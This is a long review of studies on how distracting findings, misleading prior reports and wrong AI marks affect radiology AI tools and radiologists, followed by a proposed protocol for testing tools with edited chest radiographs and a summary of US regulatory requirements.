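Restrepo and colleagues also added reports that, unlike the misleading notes, were mostly about parts of the body other than the chest. They used GPT-5 to write up to five fictitious earlier reports per patient: a brain MRI, an abdominal CT, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and a chest X-ray.

| Model | Accuracy with no added reports | Accuracy with five | Correct answers that became wrong, by number of reports |
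| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 85% | About 1% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 84% | 1–3% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 85% | 71% | 9–19% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 79% | 66% | 9–18% |

The least stable model, Janus-Pro, lost up to 21% of its correct answers.

The added "irrelevant" reports were all normal when the current radiograph was abnormal, and all abnormal when it was normal, so a model influenced by the overall tone of the record would always move towards the wrong answer. The earlier chest X-ray report was also relevant, because it covered the same part of the body and contradicted the current diagnosis. A test with only knee and wrist reports, half of them normal, would better measure pure distraction.

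GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still did well, but not necessarily because they relied on the radiograph. They could still get most of the answers from the current patient's text. The result shows that they can distinguish this text from old reports, which is useful for a system that searches a patient's record, but it doesn't show that they would do as well with a second finding in the image.

#### Confident wording and salient details

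In another 2026 study, described in RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto gave ten models 400 radiology exam questions, half of them with images. They added one of three kinds of misleading statement to each question: a confident expert opinion, a suggestion that the more sophisticated answer was better, or a prominent but misleading fact.

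| Added to the question | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, with images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Salient misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |
| Preference for the sophisticated answer | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Confident expert opinion | 63.7% | 14.6% |

On text questions, the salient fact lowered scores by 4.4 points and the confident opinion lowered them by 21.1. Dietrich suggests that models discount salient but irrelevant details more easily than confident opinions because their training rewards answers that follow confident phrasing.

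This explanation fits the text questions much better than the image questions. On the image questions, the salient fact lowered scores by almost 40 points, nearly as much as the confident opinion did. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. All three kinds of statement lowered the models' scores below that, so the models were evidently following the suggestion, not just losing track of the image.

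Telling the models to identify and disregard misleading cues raised accuracy on the image questions by 15.8 points, and showing them one example of the mistake raised it by 24.9 points. Neither fully restored their original accuracy.

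## What a wrong AI mark does to the radiologist

If a reading aid marks a skin fold as a pneumothorax, the error can harm the patient only through what the clinician does next. The clinician may dismiss the mark, believe it, or concentrate on it and miss something else. Researchers study these reactions by deliberately showing clinicians incorrect AI output.

### The same 90 X-rays, read four times

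A team in Rhode Island asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart. Half of the patients had lung cancer, visible as a single nodule or mass. For each image, the radiologists decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

In the first session, the radiologists had no AI. In the other three, they believed they were evaluating new AI programs, but the researchers had invented the results. Each result labeled an image "normal" or "abnormal", and the labels were right for 78 images and wrong for the same 12 every time. In one of these sessions the radiologists heard that the AI's results would be deleted, and in the other two that they would stay on file. In the last session, a box also outlined the suspicious area whenever the result was "abnormal".

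| Session | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly gave "normal" (4 images) | Unneeded CT scans when the AI wrongly gave "abnormal" (8 images) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI, result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI, result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI, result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results clearly misled the radiologists, both when the AI missed disease and when it flagged disease in healthy patients. Even without AI, they wanted a CT scan for half of the eight healthy patients, perhaps because they had heard that all the images came from smokers aged 55 to 75.

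The differences between the three AI sessions are much less certain. The team excluded one radiologist who doubted the cover story, so each session had 20 decisions, from five people reading four images each. The improvement from 33.0% to 20.7% with the box is a difference of two or three decisions. Deleting the results reduced unneeded scans by about two decisions out of 40 (p = 0.03), and its effect on missed cancers was not significant.

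It is also unclear how the box could have helped with the missed cancers, because the AI labeled those four images "normal" and they had no box in any session. The researchers suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, which they could then spend on images without one. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read every image three times, so practice could also explain the improvement.

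Experience partly protects radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. A simulated AI suggested a rating for each, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

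### Does a box make people trust the AI more?

Prinster, Mahmood, Yi and colleagues tested this in a larger experiment, described in RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*. They gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-ray cases each. Each case included the patient's history and a diagnosis from a simulated AI. The diagnosis came with an explanation, which was either a box around the area of concern or similar images from earlier patients.

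| Physicians' accuracy | With a box | With similar past cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians accepted or rejected the AI's advice faster when it came with a box, and they were more likely to agree with it. The boxes helped considerably when the AI was right and may have done slight harm when it was wrong. On these figures, boxes would raise average accuracy unless the AI was wrong more than three quarters of the time.

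Physicians' accuracy after wrong advice was very low with either kind of explanation. But every case came with advice, so the experiment can't show how many of the cases with wrong advice they would have got wrong on their own.

A mark can also help a reader recognise a mistake. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, heat maps reduced the share of junior readers' decisions that followed misleading AI results on mammograms from 41.7% to 20.0%. This doesn't contradict the result for boxes, because Prinster and colleagues compared one kind of explanation with another, not with unexplained advice. Showing the location lets a reader check a doubtful claim but also makes them quicker to accept it.

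Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. An experiment built around wrong advice can measure how far radiologists follow it, but not how much good advice they ignore.

### Eye tracking on mammograms

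Most of these experiments used simulated AI, but *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used the real output of a commercial tool made by Lunit. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read them again with the AI's marks. The tool marked any region it scored 10 or more on a scale from 0 to 100.

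The researchers deliberately included many of the tool's mistakes. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms and put false marks on another 14. It was right about the remaining 32, of which 26 showed cancer.

#### Cancers the AI missed

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six for a typical reader. With AI, the readers' eyes also paused on fewer spots, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47. That small drop probably doesn't explain all the extra misses, so the readers may also have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the AI hadn't marked them.

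Interviews in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* suggest why a missing mark can be so persuasive. Many readers assumed that the developers had optimised the software to catch as many aneurysms as possible, and they worried little about any it might miss. They found positive results harder to dismiss, partly for legal reasons. This fits the Rhode Island team's idea that radiologists are reluctant to contradict an AI result that stays on file.

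#### Why false marks went with fewer false alarms

On the 14 mammograms with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The readers' individual pauses were also slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Taib and colleagues, in Hall 2026) interprets this as a "quicker, more superficial review" of the false marks.

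The 0.54 seconds is the length of a single pause, not the time spent on a mark or an image. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the reading times, which rose from a median of 25 seconds for images with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. (It also attributes the shorter pauses to the missed cancers, whereas the researchers' own abstract attributes them to the false marks.)

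The result shows that these readers could reject false marks, but several other things could have raised specificity, so we can't conclude that false marks improve anyone's reading.

The score next to each mark may affect how radiologists respond to it. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram on which the AI made three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something as suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. A score of 10% may have reassured them more than it alarmed them. False alarms increased in Rhode Island, where the AI only labelled the image "abnormal".

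The absence of a mark could also have helped. A reader worried about one spot might have decided it was harmless because the AI had marked a different one. The same deference would lead readers to dismiss real cancers that the AI had not marked. Comparing the positions of the readers' marks with the AI's would show how often this happened.

A third possibility is that the readers became more reluctant to call women back for further tests. They called back fewer of the healthy women with false marks, but also fewer of the women whose cancers the AI had missed. The session with AI always came second, so the AI may not have been the only cause.

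Without AI, the readers had a specificity of only 21%, meaning they called back about four in five of these healthy women. These images misled both the readers and the software, so the AI had little room to lower specificity further. A fairer test would show readers the same images with the AI switched on but its false marks hidden.

Taib and colleagues recommend that developers focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. They recommend doing this without increasing the number of marks, because more marks slow reading. These aims conflict for a given model, since lowering its threshold to catch more cancers also produces more marks.

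### One finding marked, another missed

In the Rhode Island study, the cancer was always the only abnormality of its kind in the image. A patient with several findings faces a different risk. The AI may mark one finding, and the radiologist may overlook another that it left unmarked.

Researchers first studied this with computer-aided detection (CAD), an older generation of software that marks suspicious spots. Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*, showed a radiologist 120 mammograms with different sets of simulated marks. The radiologist had to ignore the marked areas and look for abnormalities everywhere else. With no marks, the radiologist found 76% of the abnormalities. With marks on other areas, the radiologist found between 43% and 60% of the unmarked abnormalities, and fewer as the number of false marks increased.

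This is a large effect, but it comes from one person doing an unusual task. A larger study by Taplin and colleagues, described in Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. Of the cancers diagnosed within a year that CAD didn't mark, the radiologists found 37.4% without CAD and 30.1% with it. Their results for marked cancers hardly changed. The unmarked cancers were evidently harder to see, but the same radiologists still found fewer of them with CAD on. The study doesn't show whether marks elsewhere drew their attention away or whether they took the lack of a mark as reassurance.

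#### A perfect mark on the wrong problem

The most direct experiment is *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues, 2007). It repeated the group's satisfaction-of-search design, in which 16 readers read 57 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. This time, a simulated CAD mark pointed to every added nodule and nothing else, so the real abnormalities the researchers scored were unmarked.

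The AUC for these abnormalities was 0.68 without the nodule and 0.65 with the nodule and its mark. The readers reported more of the nodules than readers in an earlier experiment without CAD, so the marks helped them find nodules. But the marks didn't prevent them from missing other abnormalities.

It is less clear whether the marks worsened the effect. The nodule and its mark always appeared together, so either could have caused the drop in AUC. Only a comparison with the earlier experiment separates them, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between the two experiments (p = 0.52). Readers with CAD did seem more reluctant to report other abnormalities (p = 0.052), and Berbaum and colleagues think they may have searched less.

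#### Evidence from people without medical training

In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) trained members of the public to look for masses on mammograms. When a CAD mark was in the wrong place, participants missed more masses, raised more false alarms, and were more likely to misidentify a mass outside the mark. In later experiments at the same university, a strong warning about CAD's mistakes reduced participants' reliance on it, while a milder one had no effect. Radiologists know much better what a mass looks like, so these effects may not be the same size for them.

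#### Misplaced boxes on chest X-rays

A small study by Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, allows a comparison between a misplaced mark and no mark. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with simulated AI boxes and again, at least two weeks later, without them. In 12 of the images, the box was in the wrong place and the nodule or mass was unmarked. Another 12 had a nodule or mass but no box anywhere. The results for the misplaced boxes can be worked out from each radiologist's overall totals.

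| Nodules or masses found, out of 12 | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misplaced box, shown | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Same images, boxes hidden | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| No box, AI on | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Same images, AI off | 7 | 8 | 5 |

The misplaced boxes made the second radiologist perform far worse but did not harm the other two. The second radiologist did almost as badly when the AI marked nothing, so most of the harm seems to have come from the lack of a box on the lesion rather than from the box elsewhere. With only 12 images of each kind, the difference between zero and two lesions means little.

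Eye-tracking evidence is mixed on whether marks make radiologists search less of the rest of the image. When the boxes were correct, Matsumoto's radiologists looked at more of the lungs than they did without boxes, and spent about five seconds longer on each image. In mammography, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search (2025)* found that radiologists using AI looked more at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. They also detected cancer more accurately, so searching less of an image isn't necessarily harmful, though it becomes a problem when the AI has missed something in the part they skip.

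### Could marking everything help?

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) argues that a tool that marks every abnormality could have the opposite effect and reduce inattentional blindness, by drawing attention to findings the radiologist wasn't looking for. This is plausible, since far fewer radiologists missed the breast mass when it was named in a list of possible findings. The article also suggests that a radiologist might stop searching after finding the lesion the AI marked, but it tests neither idea.

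There is good evidence that marks help readers catch findings they have missed. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use* (2022), readers looked for several kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, first alone and then with CAD. They accepted the software's marks on 78 of 117 lesions they had initially missed. They accepted marks less often on faint lesions (55%) than on distinct ones (74%). But these readers were looking for all the abnormalities from the start, so none of the lesions was incidental to their task.

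A study of liver scans, *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* (2026), comes closer to testing a narrow task. AI marks helped radiologists find more metastases from bowel cancer without lowering specificity when only suspected metastases counted. The researchers suggest the marks counteracted satisfaction of search by pointing out further metastases after the radiologist had found an obvious one. But they didn't vary whether an obvious metastasis was present, so the marks could just have made faint ones easier to find. The further metastases were also targets of the search rather than incidental findings.

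#### Checking the report afterwards

Another approach is to use the AI only after the radiologist has finished reading the image. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) applied a commercial program to 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals and compared its findings with the signed reports. The program could flag seven kinds of problem, including nodules, pneumothorax, rib fractures and badly placed devices.

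The AI flagged 5,289 X-rays, about one in five. A radiologist employed by the manufacturer reviewed these and sent 47 to the hospitals' own radiologists, who confirmed that 35 contained an important finding missing from the report. These findings were 25 nodules or masses, six small pneumothoraces and four consolidations. One nodule was a metastasis in a patient with ovarian cancer whose X-ray had been reported as normal.

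That is one confirmed miss for every 151 flags. The review still took under five hours, or about three seconds per flag, because most of the flags were obviously wrong or unimportant. Such brief checks may have overlooked some real misses, and the program couldn't flag anything it had missed itself, so 35 is a minimum. The study also excluded bedside X-rays, which usually come from sicker patients and may show more incidental findings.

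The AI's comments came after the first reading, so they couldn't distract or falsely reassure the radiologist during it. They also came too late to help with any urgent decision made before the second check. A radiologist who expects a second check might still read less carefully, but Topff and colleagues couldn't measure this effect because they ran the program on reports that radiologists had already written.

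## How to test a reading aid for distraction

A hospital can measure distraction before it starts using a reading aid. The test proposed here is not an established standard. It follows Berbaum's satisfaction-of-search experiments, which showed the same radiograph with and without an added nodule. The tester makes these pairs with an image editor such as RadEdit. As a control, the tester also covers an irrelevant region, as the masking experiments did, to see how much a mask disrupts the model by itself. The test needs only the tool's output, so a hospital can run it on a commercial product without the manufacturer's help.

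### Three versions of every image

Suppose the tool looks for pneumothorax. The tester collects 400 radiographs that show one and 400 that don't, using CT scans from the same day to confirm the diagnosis where possible. Each radiograph then appears in three versions:

- Unchanged
- With an incidental finding, such as a healed rib fracture, added away from the pneumothorax
- With a neutral edit, in which the same editor redraws an area of the same size in the same place but adds nothing

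Radiographs with a pneumothorax show whether an added finding, such as a fracture, makes the tool miss the pneumothorax, and radiographs without one show whether the added finding causes false alarms. Both are necessary because if a tool treats fractures as a sign of pneumothorax, adding a fracture would improve its sensitivity, and the error would show up only as false alarms on the radiographs without a pneumothorax.

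The neutral edit controls for the traces that editing leaves, such as a faint seam or an unusually smooth texture, because a model may react to these instead of the fracture. The difference in the model's output between the two edited versions is the best estimate of the fracture's effect. A neutral edit can't reproduce traces that appear only when the editing tool draws something new, such as a halo around a pacemaker. A stricter control would add the finding and then erase it.

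All three versions need the same size, file format and compression, so that a difference in resolution can't hide part of the effect, as it may have in Idis. If a radiograph has no pneumothorax, the tester can copy the position of one from another radiograph and place the added finding away from that spot.

### Choosing what to insert

The four kinds of insertion test for different errors:

| Insertion | Example for a pneumothorax tool | Error it could reveal |
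| --- | --- | --- |
| Device | Pacemaker or chest drain | The tool uses the device as a shortcut |
| Old injury | Healed rib fracture | The tool treats an old injury as a sign of a new one |
| Second disease | Mass in the other lung | The second disease draws the answer or the mark away from the target |
| Look-alike | Skin fold | The tool mistakes the fold for the edge of a collapsed lung |

Some inserted findings are real evidence of a pneumothorax. A chest drain or a fresh rib fracture can accompany one, so a good tool might raise its score slightly when either is added to an image of a healthy chest, even though the correct answer is still "no". A healed fracture is almost irrelevant to whether a pneumothorax is present.

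Before running the tool, the tester should write down which insertions should leave the score unchanged, which may change it, and in which direction. Otherwise it is too easy to explain away a bad result. Even if an insertion may change the score, the tool should still give the right yes-or-no answer when the pneumothorax is obvious or clearly absent.

The size and number of the inserted findings, and their distance from the target, may all affect accuracy. In Idis, accuracy fell as the added objects became larger or more numerous. Testing three sizes, three numbers and three distances for all four kinds of insertion would require 108 combinations, leaving fewer than four of the 400 radiographs for each. It is more practical to run the main test with one standard setting, such as a single medium-sized finding on the other side of the chest, and then vary one property at a time. When the finding's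 size or position changes, the neutral edit has to change to match.

### Checking the edits

Image editors still make mistakes, and even a few can distort the results. RadEdit makes unintended changes at a rate of 7.1%, so about 28 of 400 edited radiographs would contain one, almost as many as the answers that go wrong in the worked example below. Afaq and Raza's editor, at 1.7%, would produce about seven such radiographs. The tester should therefore check every edit, not a sample.

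Whether an edit succeeds also depends on the finding being added. In a larger set of requests scored against fixed criteria, Afaq and Raza found that 98.1% of edits adding an effusion were valid, compared with 90.1% of those adding atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). They tested six diseases but no devices or old fractures, so a hospital would have to test for itself how well an editor draws a pacemaker.

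Software can do part of the checking. If the editor pastes the edited region into the original radiograph, every pixel outside that region should match the original, and subtracting one image from the other will confirm this. Pasting keeps the target unchanged, but the subtraction doesn't show whether the new finding looks real or whether the editor has added something else inside the region.

Two radiologists should check this without knowing which version they are viewing. They would see the images in random order, with the versions of each radiograph in separate sessions, and record whether the target is present, its location and size, what else they see and how realistic the image looks. A third radiologist would settle disagreements. Before any discussion, Afaq and Raza's two readers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for the new editor's images. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with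 1 meaning perfect agreement.

The mixture should also include real, unedited images. Cooke and colleagues had radiologists read 800 images edited by RoentMod, of which 93% looked realistic, but they included no real radiographs and acknowledge that this may have made the results too optimistic. Leaving out real images can also make the results too pessimistic. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with over 35 years' experience rated the realism of 70 edited and 30 real mammograms on a scale of 1 to 5. Both kinds often received a 2 or 3. Without the real mammograms, the low scores would have looked like a result of the editing.

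If an edit fails, the tester should discard all three versions of that radiograph before seeing any of the tool's output. The tester should also drop any kind of finding whose edits often fail. Cooke and colleagues stopped using lung nodules and emphysema because RoentMod had added them to only 70% and 76% of the intended images, respectively. They also warn that edits can leave changes too subtle for people to see, and the neutral edit is the main protection against those changes.

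### What to measure

| Measure | Images | What to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in target score | All | The score after the edit minus the score before it |
| Sensitivity lost | With the target | The fall in the share that the tool flags |
| False alarms gained | Without the target | The rise in the share that the tool flags |
| Misplaced marks | All | Marks labelled "pneumothorax" that aren't on one, with a separate count for marks on the added finding |
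| Dropped targets | With the target, for tools that write reports | Reports that mention the target before the edit but not after it |

Scores can reveal changes that don't alter a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a tool raises an alarm at 60, and an added fracture lowers its score for a large pneumothorax from 90 to 65. The answer is still "yes", but the same 25-point fall would make the tool miss a small pneumothorax that started at 70. A score of 70 may be high for one tool and ordinary for another, so to compare models, Cooke and colleagues converted each model's scores into percentiles of the scores it gave to a whole collection of images.

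The position of the tool's mark helps identify the type of error. If an added skin fold causes a false alarm and the mark is on the fold, the tool has probably misclassified the fold as a pneumothorax. If an added pacemaker raises the score but the mark is on healthy lung elsewhere, it is more likely that the tool learned to associate pacemakers with the finding.

Written reports need more careful scoring. If the image shows a pneumothorax, a report that says "no pneumothorax" is wrong, whereas one that doesn't mention it may only be incomplete, so the tester should count the two separately. The instruction has to ask for a full report, since a narrow one makes omissions more likely, as in Shin's experiments. The tester should also record whether the report mentions the added finding, because a model can avoid being distracted by a lung mass by failing to detect it, which is also a fault.

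If sensitivity and false alarms both fall, the tool may only have raised its threshold for reporting anything, as the radiologists did in Berbaum's 2015 experiment. Comparing d′ or the AUC across versions would show whether accuracy has fallen too.

### A worked example

Suppose the tool correctly flags 320 of the 400 unchanged radiographs with a pneumothorax, and the edits have these (invented) effects:

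| Version | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Sensitivity | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | – | – | 80% | – |
| Healed fracture added | 30 | 10 | 75% | 5 points |
| Neutral edit | 12 | 9 | 79.25% | 0.75 points |

The fracture costs the tool 30 correct answers and gains it 10, a net loss of 20 out of 400, or 5 points. McNemar's test shows whether a loss like this could easily be due to chance. It uses only the images whose answer changed, because if the edit had no real effect, about as many answers should improve as get worse. The statistic is

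*(right to wrong − wrong to right)² ÷ (right to wrong + wrong to right)*

For the fracture, the statistic is 20² ÷ 40 = 10. If the edit had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 10 or more about 0.2% of the time. For the neutral edit, it is 3² ÷ 21 = 0.43, which is well within the range expected by chance.

Subtracting the neutral edit's 0.75 points leaves 4.25 points due to the fracture. The tester should also compare the two edited versions directly, because one significant result and one non-significant result don't prove that the edits differ. The tool gets 17 more images right with the neutral edit than with the fracture. If no image's answer changed under both edits, 39 images are right only with the neutral edit and 22 only with the fracture, and the statistic is 17² ÷ 61 = 4.7. If the changes overlap as much as possible, the counts are 18 and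 1, and the statistic is 15.2.

The fracture therefore has a statistically significant effect in either case, but the size of the effect is uncertain. With no overlap, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 8.1 points.

#### Why a flip rate isn't enough

Of the 320 answers that were right at first, 9.4% become wrong with the fracture and 3.8% with the neutral edit. Reporting only the 9.4% would exaggerate the problem, because it doesn't account for the errors that editing alone causes or the 10 answers that went from wrong to right.

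#### Several tests at once

Testing sensitivity and specificity for four kinds of insertion requires eight comparisons, and each added comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. Holm's correction reduces this risk by ranking the p-values and requiring the smallest to be below 0.05 ÷ 8, or about 0.006, the next below 0.05 ÷ 7, and so on until one fails. The fracture's p-value of 0.002 against the unchanged images would pass. The direct comparison with the neutral edit might not, since its p-value could be as high as 0.03.

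#### When is a tool robust enough?

A non-significant result doesn't show that a tool is robust, because a small test can miss a real effect. It is better to choose an acceptable loss in advance, such as 3 points, and check that the confidence interval includes no larger loss. Even the harmless-looking neutral edit only just passes, with an interval from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 3.0.

Whether a loss of accuracy is acceptable also depends on how many patients it affects. Suppose a healed fracture lowers both sensitivity and specificity by 4 points. Among 1,000 patients with such a fracture, 50 of whom have a pneumothorax, the tool would miss about two more of the 50 and raise about 38 more false alarms among the other 950.

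### Models whose answers vary

A vision-language model may answer differently when it sees the same image twice. Suppose it has an 80% chance of getting any unchanged radiograph right, and a 75% chance once an irrelevant fracture is added. If the tester runs both versions of 400 radiographs once each, about 80 answers will go from right to wrong and about 60 from wrong to right. The loss is 5 points, but McNemar's statistic is only 20² ÷ 140 = 2.9, so the test would probably miss a real effect.

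The tester can reduce the effect of random variation by running every version several times and comparing the share of correct answers for each image. In this example, ten runs would reduce the standard error of the loss in accuracy from 2.9 points to 0.9. The tester could also run the unchanged images as two separate batches to measure how often answers change between identical runs. If each batch ran every image once, this model would change about 128 of its 400 answers.

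Treating ten runs on one patient as if they were ten patients would make the confidence interval much too narrow. A bootstrap avoids this by drawing patients at random, with replacement, keeping all the results for each patient drawn, and recalculating the loss. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the loss varies with the choice of patients. Afaq and Raza resampled patients this way 5,000 times, because many of them had contributed several edits.

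Turning off a model's randomness removes most of this variation. But if the hospital's product will run with randomness on, the test should too.

### Models that miss most of their targets

A distraction test reveals little about a model that can't find the target in the first place. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes an example, a study of six VLMs by researchers in Kobe and Zurich. They used 247 radiographs, 154 of which contained a single nodule (average size 17.3 mm). They gave five of the models a general request for a concise report and gave the sixth no text. Two radiologists then decided whether each report described a nodule.

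The counts below come from the abstract *Performance of Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Lung Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs* or are calculated from the percentages reported in AuntMinnie.

| Model | Nodule reported, 154 images with one | Nodule reported, 93 images without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-Rad | 42 (27.3%) | 27 (29.0%) |
| RadVLM | 17 (11.0%) | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 12 (7.8%) | 11 (11.8%) |
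| GPT-4o-mini | 10 (6.5%) | 6 (6.5%) |
| MedGemma-4b-it | 8 (5.2%) | 0 |
| CheXpert Plus | 1 (0.6%) | 4 (4.3%) |

LLaVA-Rad had the highest sensitivity, but it reported nodules slightly more often in images without one than in images with one. Only RadVLM and MedGemma were clearly more likely to report a nodule when there was one. The models might have done better if the prompt had asked about nodules, and none of them is among today's leading models, so the results don't show what a current VLM can do.

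CheXpert Plus and LLaVA-Rad would give misleading results in a distraction test. CheXpert Plus found only one nodule, so an edit could make it lose at most one correct answer, and it would look almost perfectly robust. LLaVA-Rad could look easily distracted. If its answers are unrelated to the nodule and an edit makes it answer afresh, it will lose about 31 of its 42 correct answers and gain about 31 others. Its flip rate would be 73%, even though its sensitivity hadn't changed and nothing had distracted it.

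Low sensitivity is common. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2, all since superseded, on more than 10,000 chest X-rays. The models missed many pneumothoraces of every size. Hall (2026) reports in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* that commercial products from seven manufacturers had sensitivities for lung cancer ranging from 20.8% to 77.8%.

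The tester should therefore run the unchanged images first and continue only if the tool clearly separates those with the target from those without. If it doesn't, adding images with more obvious targets may help, though the results will then apply only to such targets. Keeping only the images the tool got right would be a mistake. The tool's answers on them can only stay the same or get worse, so even a neutral edit would appear harmful.

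### A second arm with real images

The second arm of the test uses only real radiographs, because edited images may mislead in ways that neither the radiologists nor the neutral edit reveal. For each patient with a pneumothorax and a healed rib fracture, the tester finds another patient with a pneumothorax of similar size but no fracture, imaged in the same view. The two patients should also match as closely as possible in illness severity and chest drains, since a drain could easily influence the tool more than the fracture does. The tester then pairs patients without a pneumothorax in the same way.

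This arm needs many more images because the model's answers for two different patients can differ for many reasons besides the fracture, which hides the fracture's effect just as the model's randomness does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 75%, the tester would need about 310 edited pairs if answers change as often as in the worked example, but about 1,100 matched pairs if the answers within each pair are unrelated. Good matching would reduce the second number. A hospital may not have that many patients with an uncommon combination of findings, so this arm may have to cover only common combinations or use images from several hospitals.

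If both arms show a similar loss, the result is convincing, because the edits and the matching are unlikely to fail in the same way. A loss only in the edited images suggests that the editing caused a problem or that the matched arm was too small. A loss only in the matched real images suggests that the patients with fractures differed in some other way, or that the added fractures were too unlike real ones to affect the tool.

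Neither arm shows what a radiologist would do with the changed output. To find out, the tester could give radiologists a random selection of the images with the tool's marks, as Berbaum did with simulated CAD. Showing them only the images where the tool changed its answer would exaggerate the harm.

### What US regulators ask for

US rules already require some testing on patients with more than one disease. AGORA's *21 CFR § 892.2070 ("Medical image analyzer")* covers software that marks possible abnormalities for a clinician, including nodules on chest radiographs. It requires developers to test enough patients from important subgroups to estimate the software's performance in each, and its examples of subgroups include patients with "concomitant diseases". eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, a rule from June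 2026, has the same wording for software that takes measurements from images. The rule for triage software, published by govinfo, refers to "associated diseases".

These rules don't specify which diseases to include or how many patients are enough. They also don't require pairs of images that differ in only one finding, so a developer can comply by comparing different groups of patients, which can't show what caused a difference in performance. Hospitals may not see the results either. Labelling for image analyzers must summarise performance by relevant confounders, but the rule's examples are lesion and organ characteristics, disease stages and imaging equipment, not other diseases. A hospital can still ask the manufacturer for its results in patients with several findings.

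The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), isn't binding, but it recommends planning subgroup analyses in advance, including by "disease variables" and other factors that could affect performance. It also recommends testing how robust a model is to foreseeable changes in its input and measuring whether repeated runs agree. However, a subgroup needs enough patients for a statistically reliable result only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

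Developers will have to keep submitting evidence before they can sell these tools. In April 2026 the FDA rejected a petition to exempt some detection, diagnosis and triage software from review, citing variable performance and the risk of false results (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). The petition came from Harrison.ai (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*).

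Requirements for AI that writes reports are less settled. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, the FDA proposes testing a device's competence on benchmarks and then confirming the results in clinical use. The law firm Katten notes that the FDA acknowledges these devices can give varying answers, but that the paper isn't guidance and sets no requirements.

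Researchers also have reporting checklists, and the FDA's draft cites three: CONSORT-AI for reports of clinical trials, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols and DECIDE-AI for early clinical studies. CONSORT-AI has an item on analyzing the AI's errors, but a trial can satisfy it without breaking the errors down by what else was in the image.

### Published tests that come close

Cooke and colleagues' experiment with RoentMod is similar to this design. They added one disease at a time to real radiographs, had radiologists check the edits, and measured how the scores for other diseases changed. But they started only from radiographs with no reported findings, so the experiment can show false alarms but not missed targets. They also had no neutral edit, so some of the change in scores could come from the editing itself.

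Both gaps would be fairly easy to fill. RoentMod edits an image in less than two seconds on a consumer graphics card, so making the 1,600 edited images for 800 radiographs would take under an hour. Most of the work would be checking them. The tester would also need an editor that can keep the added finding away from the target, since RoentMod cannot restrict its changes to one area.

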